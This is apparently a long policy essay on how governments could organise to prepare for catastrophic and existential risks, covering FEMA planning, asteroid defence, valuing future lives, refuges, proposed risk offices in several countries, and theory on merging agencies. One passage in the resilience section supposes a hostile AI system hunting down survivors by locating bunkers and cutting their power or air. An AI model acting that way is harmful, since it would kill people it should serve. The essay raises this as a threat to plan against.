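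Public documents don't show whether officials have written the annex, but they suggest that basic preparation is unfinished. Thomas and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that emergency managers rarely practise coordinating in large, long-lasting incidents, especially when infrastructure has failed. In November RAND published research for the Department of Homeland Security on how to recognise a potential catastrophe early. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026) gives emergency managers diagnostic questions for this purpose. The questions should help, but an agency with a well-tested catastrophe strategy would probably have had them already.

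FEMA was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, and states didn't know what federal support to expect, according to Brown (2026) in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*. Gardner (2026) reports in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* that the agency's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, then issued a memorandum on its scope that essentially redefined "emergency management".

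Under the White House strategy of June 2026, states would build reliable stockpiles and households would keep basic supplies. Both would help in a catastrophe. But the strategy gives states more of the responsibility, while the annex has to cover cases where state governments may barely function. Officials can reconcile the strategy with the annex only if the federal government keeps enough capacity of its own for the worst cases.

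Even a completed exercise would be weak evidence that agencies are prepared. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal agencies held two large national exercises before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and were still largely unprepared for it. The requirement to report to Congress afterwards may therefore matter more than the exercise itself, if someone checks whether agencies fix the faults found.

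### Planetary defence

Small specialist offices have a better record with asteroids than with any other hazard. In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that a single official was managing a loosely organised programme to find dangerous asteroids. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office funds telescope surveys, warns the rest of the government about possible impacts and develops ways to deflect asteroids. It also runs exercises with FEMA, which would handle the emergency response to an impact.

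In 1998 NASA set itself ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Astronomers reached that goal around 2010, and none of the asteroids they found is likely to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to asteroids at least 140 metres across, with a deadline of 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found less than half of the estimated 25,000. Asteroids of this size could destroy a city or a region but not humanity, so the surveys are most complete for the asteroids that matter most to existential risk.

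In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. To succeed, the test had to shorten Dimorphos's orbit of almost 12 hours by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, partly because the debris flying off gave the asteroid an extra push.

DART's success doesn't mean that NASA could deflect an asteroid capable of killing everyone. An asteroid ten kilometres across has roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so moving it would take a much greater push or many years' warning. The surveys have probably done more than DART to reduce worry about extinction, by finding no such asteroid on course for the Earth.

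The office has also shown how to handle an uncertain warning. In early 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. NASA published the figure and kept updating it until further observations brought it close to zero.

This office would be hard to copy for other hazards because asteroids are unusually easy to work on. Astronomers can count how many they have found, and no company or army loses anything when NASA looks for them. An office for AI or engineered pathogens would have neither advantage. A single body for existential risk should leave planetary defence at NASA, which has the telescopes, spacecraft and engineers. Moving the office would separate it from them for little obvious gain. The new body could concentrate on preparing for the failed harvests that would follow if deflection did not work.

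### What future generations are worth

How much a government should spend on preparing for humanity to survive a catastrophe depends heavily on whether it counts people who don't exist yet. Longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give great weight to the far future, usually rests on the number of people who could live. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the far future, and that the view would justify a major reallocation of resources if correct.

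If 100 million people were born every year for another million years, there would be 100 trillion future people. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million future lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 lives among the eight billion people alive today. By this rough calculation, almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth almost any sacrifice.

Each step is open to dispute. Many people think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so extinction would be bad mainly for those who died. The million years may also be too optimistic. If humanity faced a constant 1% risk of extinction every century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, which reduces the 100 trillion to one trillion. Future people would still outnumber those alive today by more than a hundred to one, so this objection fails unless the risk is much higher. A person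 can also care about extinction without counting future lives, for example because it would waste what earlier generations built and passed on.

Governments normally discount future benefits, which weakens the case for protecting people far in the future. At 7% a year, the highest rate that American regulators use, saving about 870 lives a century from now counts the same as saving one life today. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk itself makes a society discount the future more, because people gain less from a long-term investment if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. A greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. The paper proposes that governments commit themselves in advance through binding treaties and other far-sighted arrangements. Some countries have tried offices that represent future generations.

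Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations. They start with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

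They estimate that a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, AI safety research and steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They then value it as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the decade's risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 181,500 |
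| Value at $7 million per life, the bottom of the US transport department's range | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefit exceeds the cost even with Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the package worth more than five times its cost.

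The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about each measure. On their cautious figures, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, only 3% of the risk they start with, which seems achievable. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it, which would be much harder. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasts of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

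The two ways of valuing the future lead to similar choices about how to spend the next few hundred billion dollars, since vaccines and AI safety research protect both present and future people. They diverge on spending beyond that. Shulman and Thornley think a government that fully accepted the longtermist argument would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund tiny reductions in risk. It might pay people to live in underground colonies, permanently cut off from the world. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would be entitled to do so.

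Refuges are the clearest case of disagreement. They would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, but those few could prevent extinction. Emergency food for whole populations is different because it could save billions of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

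This is a sensible rule for a public body because it can justify most of its budget by the same test used for road safety and let voters' concerns decide the rest. Public opinion may also be easier to change than it looks. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about the long term. But people who agree with a survey question may not agree to a tax, and cost–benefit figures are more likely to persuade a finance ministry than to interest the public.

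### Where resilience gives little protection

Food stores and refuges protect against some catastrophes much better than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks by how they would kill the last survivors, and the table uses their five types.

| How the catastrophe defeats the last survivors | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| It ruins the environment they live in | Dust from an asteroid stops harvests | Stocks, and food that needs little sunlight |
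| It travels with people | A deadly pandemic | Islands and isolated refuges |
| It removes an ability they need | A collapse from which civilisation never recovers | Tools, seeds and practical knowledge |
| It reaches everywhere on Earth | A burst of gamma rays from space | Settlements on other planets |
| It seeks them out | A hostile AI system | Very little, once it is strong enough |

Space settlement, the usual answer to the fourth type, would help only if the settlers could survive without supplies from Earth, and nobody is close to building such a settlement. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would still have air and water that Mars lacks, so a refuge here would be far cheaper for most hazards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that some scholars, including the political scientist Daniel Deudney, think expansion into space would increase other risks. For instance, people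 able to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. A body responsible for existential risk therefore has little reason to pay for settlements now.

A hostile AI system is the hardest case because it could anticipate survivors' plans and respond to them. Unlike asteroid dust or a virus, an AI system trying to make sure that nobody survived could search for bunkers or wait until people left an island. It might have read the published plans for refuges, and it could target the power or air supply of any it found. In the formula, e would be close to 100%, and no amount of stored food would halve it. Moving to another planet would not solve the problem either, since machines can travel through space more easily than people can.

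Engineered pathogens fall somewhere in between. An island that closed its borders in time might escape a single outbreak, but an attacker could release the pathogen there too. Mirror bacteria might be worse still if they could spread through soil, water and air, because closed borders would not keep them out.

Resilience is still worth having against lesser AI disasters. If an AI system shut down power grids without trying to kill everyone, people would need the same radios, generators and food as in any other long blackout. These supplies might also reduce the harm a system could do while people could still shut it down. But once a hostile system is powerful enough to hunt for survivors, it is too late to prepare, so nearly all the money for that danger should go to prevention and early response.

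## Forms the institution could take

A call for a single body responsible for existential risk could mean one that can do any or all of several things, such as warn ministers, buy emergency food or stop a dangerous experiment. Warning ministers takes only a good report, but buying food takes money and stopping an experiment takes legal authority. The table separates six powers.

| Power | What the body may do | Example |
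|---|---|---|
| Assess | Study risks and report the findings | RAND, in its 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security |
| Advise | Recommend actions that ministers may reject | Britain's Climate Change Committee |
| Coordinate | Bring departments together and settle who does what | The Cabinet Office in a large emergency |
| Spend | Pay for work from its own budget | NASA's planetary defence office |
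| License | Permit or refuse an activity before it starts | Britain's fertility regulator |
| Command | Order other public bodies or companies to act | The European Commission, when it orders the recall of an AI model |

Suppose a body finds that its country couldn't feed itself after a supereruption. If it can only assess, it publishes the finding. If it can advise, it recommends a stockpile, and if it can coordinate, it gets the agriculture, energy and transport ministries to agree on a plan. It needs a budget to buy the food itself, and a power of command to make supermarkets hold larger stocks. A licensing power would be useless here because human activity doesn't cause supereruptions, but for a new AI model it might matter more than all the other powers.

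People who propose a single body are often vague about which powers it should have. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* called for one independent statutory body "responsible for whole system preparedness and response", but the duties it described were consulting experts and giving the government strategic advice. The more detailed proposals for New Zealand, Britain and the United States also concentrate on assessing, advising and coordinating, and none would give the new body licensing powers.

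### New Zealand: a commissioner who answers to Parliament

*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) begins with the problems that arise when ordinary departments handle extreme risks. Departments are busy with daily work, and each thinks its own risks are the important ones. Politicians focus on the next election. New Zealand's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, and its leaders had not considered closing the border or managing quarantine, the measures that later worked best against Covid-19.

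Boyd and Wilson concluded from these failures that a body for extreme risks should be anticipatory, central enough to compare all the risks, able to coordinate, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. They then compared eight possible structures.

| Structure | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, close to the top | Open to political use; keeps its risk register secret |
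| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent, with a duty to report in public | Outside the government, so ministers can ignore the advice |
| Select committee of MPs | Likely to last; can hold inquiries | MPs have their own agendas and have made too little use of experts |
| Independent commission | Advice at a distance from politics | Also easy to ignore; might struggle to cover so many subjects |
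| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills that every ministry could use | Its work can change when the adviser does |
| Ministry for the Future | Could gather the most expertise in one place | Its minister may soften the advice; hard to work across departments |
| Auditor-general | Apolitical, with wide powers already | Risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every agency | Expertise stays where the work is | Familiar issues drown out new ones |

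Boyd and Wilson chose the commissioner, ideally working with a select committee. New Zealand already has a parliamentary commissioner for the environment, and they thought a similar office for extreme risks could have all seven features if Parliament designed it that way.

The comparison is a little generous to the commissioner. Boyd and Wilson judged the prime minister's risk team by how it behaved, but the commissioner, who didn't exist, by what a good law might achieve. They also marked down an independent commission for not being central enough, although a commissioner would sit outside the government too. They accept that other structures could work if they were built around the same seven features.

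The larger difficulty with a commissioner is that some of the work Boyd and Wilson want done needs powers the office wouldn't have. They want the government to rank every extreme risk by how much harm the government could avoid, and sometimes to stop existing preparations and move the money to better ones. A commissioner could produce the ranking but couldn't move the money. Boyd and Wilson also concede that ministers seem to have ignored some of the environment commissioner's advice.

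A commissioner could have some influence without the power to give orders. A 2020 law requires the head of each New Zealand department to publish a briefing on long-term issues every three years, independently of ministers. Boyd and Wilson suggest that the commissioner could help with the parts on risk, and so reach the officials who control budgets. They also think publicity would put pressure on ministers, because a government that has publicly acknowledged a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it. That is probably true of a risk voters already worry about, but it is less convincing for a supereruption, which a government could accept without much of the public noticing.

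### Britain: a chief risk officer

Banks and other large companies often manage risk through "three lines of defence". The people who run the business manage its risks, a separate risk department checks on them, and independent auditors check both. These lines are unrelated to the three layers of prevention, response and resilience. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) adapted the system for the British government, and *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made it part of a broader plan for extreme risks.

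The first line of defence would be eight units inside government departments, with 24 civil servants between them. The health department, for example, would have a six-person unit for biological security, and two people would look after the safety of the electricity grid. The second line would be a chief risk officer with a staff of ten, who would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for dealing with it. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside the government, whose 13 staff would audit the whole system and look for risks for which no minister was clearly responsible.

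Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year. About half would pay for the three lines, and the rest would give the chief risk officer a fund to start making changes. That fund would be far too small to build a vaccine factory or fill a grain store.

Ord and colleagues argue that the British government lacks clear accountability more than it lacks coordination. They knew of no mechanism across government for checking the quality of departments' plans. Before Covid-19, the estimate in the public risk register was that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Britain had made a similar mistake with volcanic ash. Officials added it to the national risk assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had shown the danger.

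This plan leaves specialists where they are. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, in which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later summarised the proposal, compares the chief risk officer to an orchestra conductor, who "is not expected to moonlight as a soloist". Only one person in the officer's office would cover AI, for instance, so the office could ask whether the AI testers had a plan but could hardly test a model itself.

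The plan's weak point is the chief risk officer's limited authority over ministers. In a company, a chief risk officer who can't persuade the chief executive can go to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. British ministers answer to the prime minister and Parliament, and an official can't make them do anything without backing from one or the other. Ord and colleagues propose that the officer report both to a senior civil servant and to the chair of an oversight committee, who would be the institute's head or a parliamentarian. Neither could overrule a minister. Ord also wanted the office ideally to be both an extension of an existing Cabinet Office unit and a public body at a distance from ministers. This would be hard to achieve, since the closeness that gives the office influence would also reduce its independence.

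*Managing extreme risks*, from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, has a better answer to the problem of authority. It recommends a modified version of the three lines in which a powerful minister chairs a cabinet committee on risks that cross departments. A stronger Cabinet Office unit would check departments' preparations, and the most senior civil servant in each department would be explicitly responsible for its plans. Ministers would then face pressure from a colleague instead of an official. However, the system would depend heavily on who the chair was and how long they stayed.

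British governments have been wary of the idea in any form. A House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. According to Wired-Gov, the office would have set resilience standards and audited preparedness. This would have combined the second and third lines, which CSER says must stay separate so that nobody audits their own work. In its reply, the UK Government postponed a decision on both the office and the officer until a wider reform of risk management.

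The government still had no chief risk officer by March 2023, as James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published *Future Proof*, complained in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023). It had appointed a resilience director instead. At the same hearing, Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, praised the director but worried that the post answered to two officials, an arrangement that "never inspires confidence". His concern also applies to Ord's plan, because the chief risk officer would have two bosses, although one would be independent of the civil service.

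The Covid-19 inquiry revived the question in 2024 by recommending an independent statutory body. Hallett called this the most important of the inquiry's ten recommendations, but ministers avoided creating the body, as Markson (2025) reports in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd January 2025* (2025), the government argued that the department with day-to-day responsibility for an issue understands it best and has the relationships needed to act. Ministers therefore kept lead departments for smaller emergencies and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in catastrophic ones.

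Hallett was not fully satisfied. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), sent that April, she repeated that departments other than the Cabinet Office had only a limited ability to oversee and coordinate the whole government. By then both sides agreed that the centre should lead in a catastrophe, but they still disagreed about whether a permanent outside body should check its work. The government's position on leadership is reasonable, but its position on outside checks is much weaker, because a Cabinet Office that both leads on catastrophes and judges its own readiness has little reason to publicise its failures.

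### Doing without a new body

A government could also take on the remit without creating an institution. Sepasspour's 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, divides the work into two kinds of policy. Overarching policy deals with catastrophic risks as a set, for example through a joint risk assessment, common warning procedures or general recovery plans. Cross-cutting policy works through ordinary fields of government, such as diplomacy, health care and infrastructure, that affect several of the risks or would be harmed by them.

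Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, points out that the threats share drivers such as geopolitical competition and technological progress. A foreign ministry that reduced tension between two nuclear powers might also reduce the pressure on them to rush the development of AI. Governments reorganise slowly, and the ministry could do this without moving its diplomats to a new agency, which would probably be much worse at diplomacy.

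Working through existing institutions could also be faster. A policy brief from CSER accepts that some political systems may need structural reform, but argues that leaders and senior officials can start improving their understanding of extreme risks without waiting for it. A new agency for existential risk could also lead other parts of government to neglect the subject. An official in the health ministry, for example, may stop thinking about the worst pandemics because they are now the agency's responsibility.

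Boyd and Wilson disagree and write that giving the task to individual departments "will never be sufficient". They may be overstating it, but they are right that somebody has to compare the risks. Even Sepasspour's overarching policies need an office to write the joint assessment and to notice when two departments each assume the other is handling a problem. Existing bodies are also least reliable when a risk is new. In 2010, nobody in a typical government was responsible for risks from advanced AI, and a general instruction to consider catastrophic risk wouldn't have assigned them to any particular department.

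Sepasspour recommends that researchers study policies that address several risks, that funders support this work, and that governments develop such policies with experts. These recommendations are sensible, but they also leave much undecided, including which official should act first.

### How Congress dropped the committee

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (S. 4488), which Senators Portman and Peters introduced on 23 June 2022, would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee of senior representatives. A senior representative of the president and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired it. The law that Congress passed six months later did not include the committee.

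| | Bill as introduced, June 2022 | Law, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A committee with a chair from the White House and one from FEMA | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA |
| Who reports to Congress | The president, once | The Secretary, every ten years |
| Intelligence chiefs and the Federal Reserve | Members | Not among the officials named |
| Review of early warning systems | Required | Not required |
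| Report on plans to keep the government running, with a proposed budget | Required | Not required |
| Forecast of whether the risk will change | Over 30 years | Over 10 years |
| Risk report in unclassified form | Required | Not required |

Most of these changes weakened the bill, although requiring the report to be repeated was an improvement. The definitions in the U.S. Code still cover everything from pandemics to asteroids, but the officials responsible have fewer duties and less backing from the president.

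*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes a new version that the Senate committee adopted on 3 August, after federal agencies had helped draft it. This first round of amendments kept the interagency committee and gave it more members. It also required the risk report every ten years and added a clause protecting the FEMA administrator's authority over civilian emergencies.

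By 11 October, the act no longer included the interagency committee. The Congressional Record (2022) for that day contains an amendment that would have added the act to the annual defence bill. The amendment's table of contents lists an "assessment of global catastrophic risk" in place of the committee and has no section on keeping the government running. The Senate committee still published its report on the old version on 13 December, ten days before the new version became law.

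None of these documents explains the change, so any reason is a guess. Cost doesn't seem to have been a recorded objection, since the Congressional Budget Office expected no effect on direct spending and didn't estimate other spending. A dispute over jurisdiction is more plausible. The clause protecting FEMA suggests that someone feared a White House committee would interfere with the agency, and the final law removes that danger by putting FEMA's head and the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge.

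The act's supporters may also have simplified it to get it into the defence bill. Other congressional committees oversee the intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve, and leaving both out would have given those committees less reason to object. This doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the law still names the Treasury and the State Department, which also answer to other committees.

Congress gave up less than it may seem, because the bill offered the interagency committee no budget or staff of its own and no power to give orders. Committees like this can stop work after two meetings and one document. The White House chair would have been the most useful part, because the Pentagon would find it harder to ignore a request from the president's representative than one from the Secretary of Homeland Security, who has the same rank as the Defense Secretary. The Super Intelligence Force's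 quick start in October 2026 shows how fast a group with White House backing can get to work, but not whether it will achieve anything.

### China's security commission

China comes closest to putting many of these risks under one powerful body. Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, chairs the Central National Security Commission, which the party decided in November 2013 to create. At its first meeting, in April 2014, Xi set out a "comprehensive" concept of national security covering eleven fields, including military, nuclear, ecological and cultural security. Official lists have since grown to about twenty fields, including biosecurity, AI, food and space.

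Biosecurity has the firmer legal basis. In February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Xi called for making it part of the national security system. Under China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, the party's central security leadership makes the main decisions on biosecurity and coordinates the work. The law covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, invasive species and biological weapons, which the United States divides among many agencies.

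The commission leaves most of this work to other bodies. The law also sets up a coordinating group of the military and the ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and the ministries carry out their usual duties. The arrangement for AI is similar, but there is no equivalent law. In May 2023 the commission called for better governance of the security of AI and online data, but the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies write and enforce the detailed rules. Even a government with highly centralised power has therefore left specialist oversight to individual ministries and agencies.

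Xi chairs the commission and controls its members' careers, so they don't have to persuade one another for long once he has made a decision. The American committee would have lacked this advantage. The commission seldom publishes anything about its meetings, so it is hard to tell how well it uses its chair's authority. Joel Wuthnow, an American scholar of Chinese security policy, called it a "black box" in the title of a 2017 article. Nothing public shows that it compares the chances of a pandemic and an AI disaster or moves money between work on the two.

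The commission also has a different purpose from a body for existential risk. China's National Security Law of 2015 describes the people's security as the aim but political security as fundamental, and in official usage political security means above all the party's hold on power. These two kinds of security can conflict. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new illness. There is no evidence that the commission was involved, but the case shows how officials who put political order first can suppress warnings that a body for catastrophic risk would need.

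Treating an issue as a security threat, which researchers call securitisation, tends to lead to secrecy and exceptional powers. Boyd and Wilson saw a mild form of it in New Zealand, where the prime minister's risk team kept its register secret. A democracy that copied the Chinese structure would have courts, elections and a free press to limit the damage, but its commission would be much less powerful than China's because no prime minister has Xi's control over officials.

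### Five forms and six powers

The table lists the powers each form would normally have in a democracy. A legislature could depart from these norms, for instance by giving a commissioner a research budget.

| Form | Assess | Advise | Coordinate | Spend | License | Command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Yes | Yes | Weakly: other ministries are its equals | Yes | Yes, if the law allows | Its own agencies | Competes with other ministries for money and territory |
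| Central unit, such as a chief risk officer's | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Only with the leader's backing | Today's crisis crowds out long-term work |
| Independent commissioner | Yes | Yes | By persuasion | No | No | No | Ministers can ignore the advice |
| Interagency committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No: members command only their own agencies | Nobody in particular answers for failure |
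| Expert panel | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Depends on others for information and for any action |

Only a ministry would normally have much money or the power to grant licences. But it would have to take most of its staff and powers from existing agencies, and such mergers have a mixed record. It also couldn't give orders to the defence or health ministry, so it would have less control over the whole problem than its size suggests.

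A central unit beside the prime minister can get departments to act but may prefer to keep its failures quiet, while a commissioner can expose failures but can't correct them. A government could have both for a few million pounds a year. The three lines of defence would provide roughly this combination, with the institute in the commissioner's place. Specialist regulators would continue to issue licences. The arrangement would need legal protection, because a new government can easily close a small office that mostly reports bad news.

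## What happens when agencies with different missions are merged

Economists and legal scholars have a theory of what tends to go wrong when one organisation takes on very different kinds of work, as a ministry for existential risk would. The United States ran something close to a test when it combined its domestic programmes against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one office in 2017. Congress broke the office up in 2026.

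### Why work that is hard to measure gets neglected

The theory began with the question of how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure some of them much better than others (Holmstrom and Milgrom, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, 1991). One of the paper's examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which are harder to test.

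In the model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result, and values the job at

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ · r · (variance of pay)

Here r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. If the employer measures a task badly, a bonus for it depends partly on luck, and the worker wants extra pay for that risk. The employer therefore keeps the bonus small. But a large bonus for a well-measured task would then draw effort away from the badly measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even when good measures exist for some of the work. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

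*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this to government agencies. Civil servants seldom earn bonuses, but Congress can punish an agency by cutting its budget or summoning its head to a hearing. Biber predicts that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. The main example is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber and also protect wildlife. Timber is easier to measure, because rare animals are hard even to find. The conflict between the goals matters as much as the difficulty of measurement, because an agency has little reason to neglect a task that makes its other work easier.

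In Biber's account, officials put more effort into the goals that their political masters can see, even if they are diligent, care about every goal and aren't controlled by an industry. This is discouraging for a body that would handle both floods and engineered pathogens, because flood rescues are easier to see than a pandemic that was prevented.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An agency divides 100 staff between a visible task, v, and an invisible one, w. Their work is worth

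10√v + 10√w

to society. The best split is 50–50, worth 141. But suppose the agency gets full credit for the visible work and only a fifth of the credit it deserves for the rest. If it follows the credit, it will maximise

10√v + 2√w

One more person adds about 5/√v of credit on the visible task and 1/√w on the invisible one. These are equal when v is 25 times w, so the fivefold difference in credit leads the agency to assign about 96 people to the visible task and 4 to the invisible one. Their combined work is worth 118.

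A legislature could restore the 141 by giving each task its own protected budget for 50 staff, in two agencies or inside one. It wouldn't have to get the split exactly right:

| Staff on v and w | Worth to society | Worth if w is really twice as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 96 and 4 | 118 | 137 |
| 70 and 30 | 138 | 193 |
| 50 and 50 | 141 | 212 |
| 20 and 80 | 134 | 224 |

Even an outdated 50–50 rule does much better than letting the agency divide its staff according to credit. The square roots exaggerate the advantage somewhat, because they make the first few people on a neglected task extremely productive.

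Protected budgets stop a director from moving money to where it would remove the most risk, which was the main advantage of a central budget. A minimum for each task is a reasonable compromise. If the law guaranteed 30 staff for each task and let the director assign the other 40, an agency that put them all on the task that earned it more credit would end up with a 70–30 split and lose very little.

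Some evidence for the theory comes from beyond the Forest Service. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those balancing more programmes perform worse. Much of the trouble comes from programmes that require staff to support and restrain the same people, as would happen in an AI office that had to both attract developers and police them. But separating conflicting missions within one organisation can cause problems such as neglected goals and poor coordination, so protected budgets are not a complete cure.

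### What separate agencies miss

Keeping agencies apart has risks too, because a problem that involves more than one of them can go unaddressed. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. Nobody put him on the watch list until August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for him when he helped hijack a plane on 11 September.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine the trade-off between clear priorities and coordination. Competing missions blur an agency's priorities, but one agency can still do better than two if the work behind the missions needs coordination. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed drilling safety. This removed an obvious conflict, since revenue is much easier to measure than safety, but it also separated people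 who needed to know about the same wells.

Biber describes a middle course in which one agency monitors another and can either only comment on its decisions or also block them. American wildlife officials, for example, can find that another agency's project would endanger a species, and campaigners can go to court to enforce the finding. An enforceable finding protects the neglected goal better than a comment does, but it causes delay and litigation. A body for existential risk could monitor an AI institute or a health department in either way without absorbing it.

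Separate agencies may also duplicate each other's work, which reformers usually regard as waste. Martin Landau, a political scientist, challenged this view in a 1969 article that opens with an airliner landing safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot had other ways to do the rudder's job. Landau thought public agencies should have similar backups. Each added backup multiplies reliability but only adds to the cost, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

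If each office misses a tenth of serious warnings, two independent offices will both miss only one in a hundred, and three will all miss only one in a thousand. Adding steps that must all work has the opposite effect. If a dangerous AI test result has to pass through six handovers, and each works 90% of the time, the result gets through only 53% of the time.

Landau's argument is weakest in assuming that offices miss warnings independently. If each office misses 10% of warnings and half of those misses come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty intelligence report, two offices will both miss about 5% of warnings, and adding more offices can't bring that below 5%. More offices also produce more false alarms.

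In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) use the carmaker Chrysler to show what can happen without spare capacity. Chrysler had adopted a system that kept no inventory of parts, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm recommend that organisations look for the failures that would be devastating and add backups there, rather than duplicate everything.

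*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) helps to distinguish redundancy that provides insurance from redundancy that is wasteful. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army separately developed nearly identical medium-range missiles. By contrast, bombers, submarines and land-based missiles deliver nuclear weapons in different ways, so one defence is unlikely to stop all three. A second team of AI testers would add little if it repeated the first team's tests but might add a lot if it used different methods.

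Extra people can also make a system less safe if they rely on one another. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this can happen with guards at nuclear sites, because each may assume that someone else is watching. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn accepts that such effects occur but replies that, as Sagan concedes, they only show the need to think carefully about how many guards to use. Additional guards may still be worth having.

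Open disagreement between agencies can also be useful. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes work by the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who hesitated to share the general enthusiasm for coordination. If a health department and an AI institute disagree about whether a model is dangerous, ministers may hear both arguments, whereas a single director in charge of both might settle the matter before it reached them.

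### The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

The American office began with a 2013 request from congressional committees for the Department of Homeland Security to review its programmes against weapons of mass destruction and consider combining them. The department proposed a single office in June 2015, but Congress barred it from spending money on one without approval.

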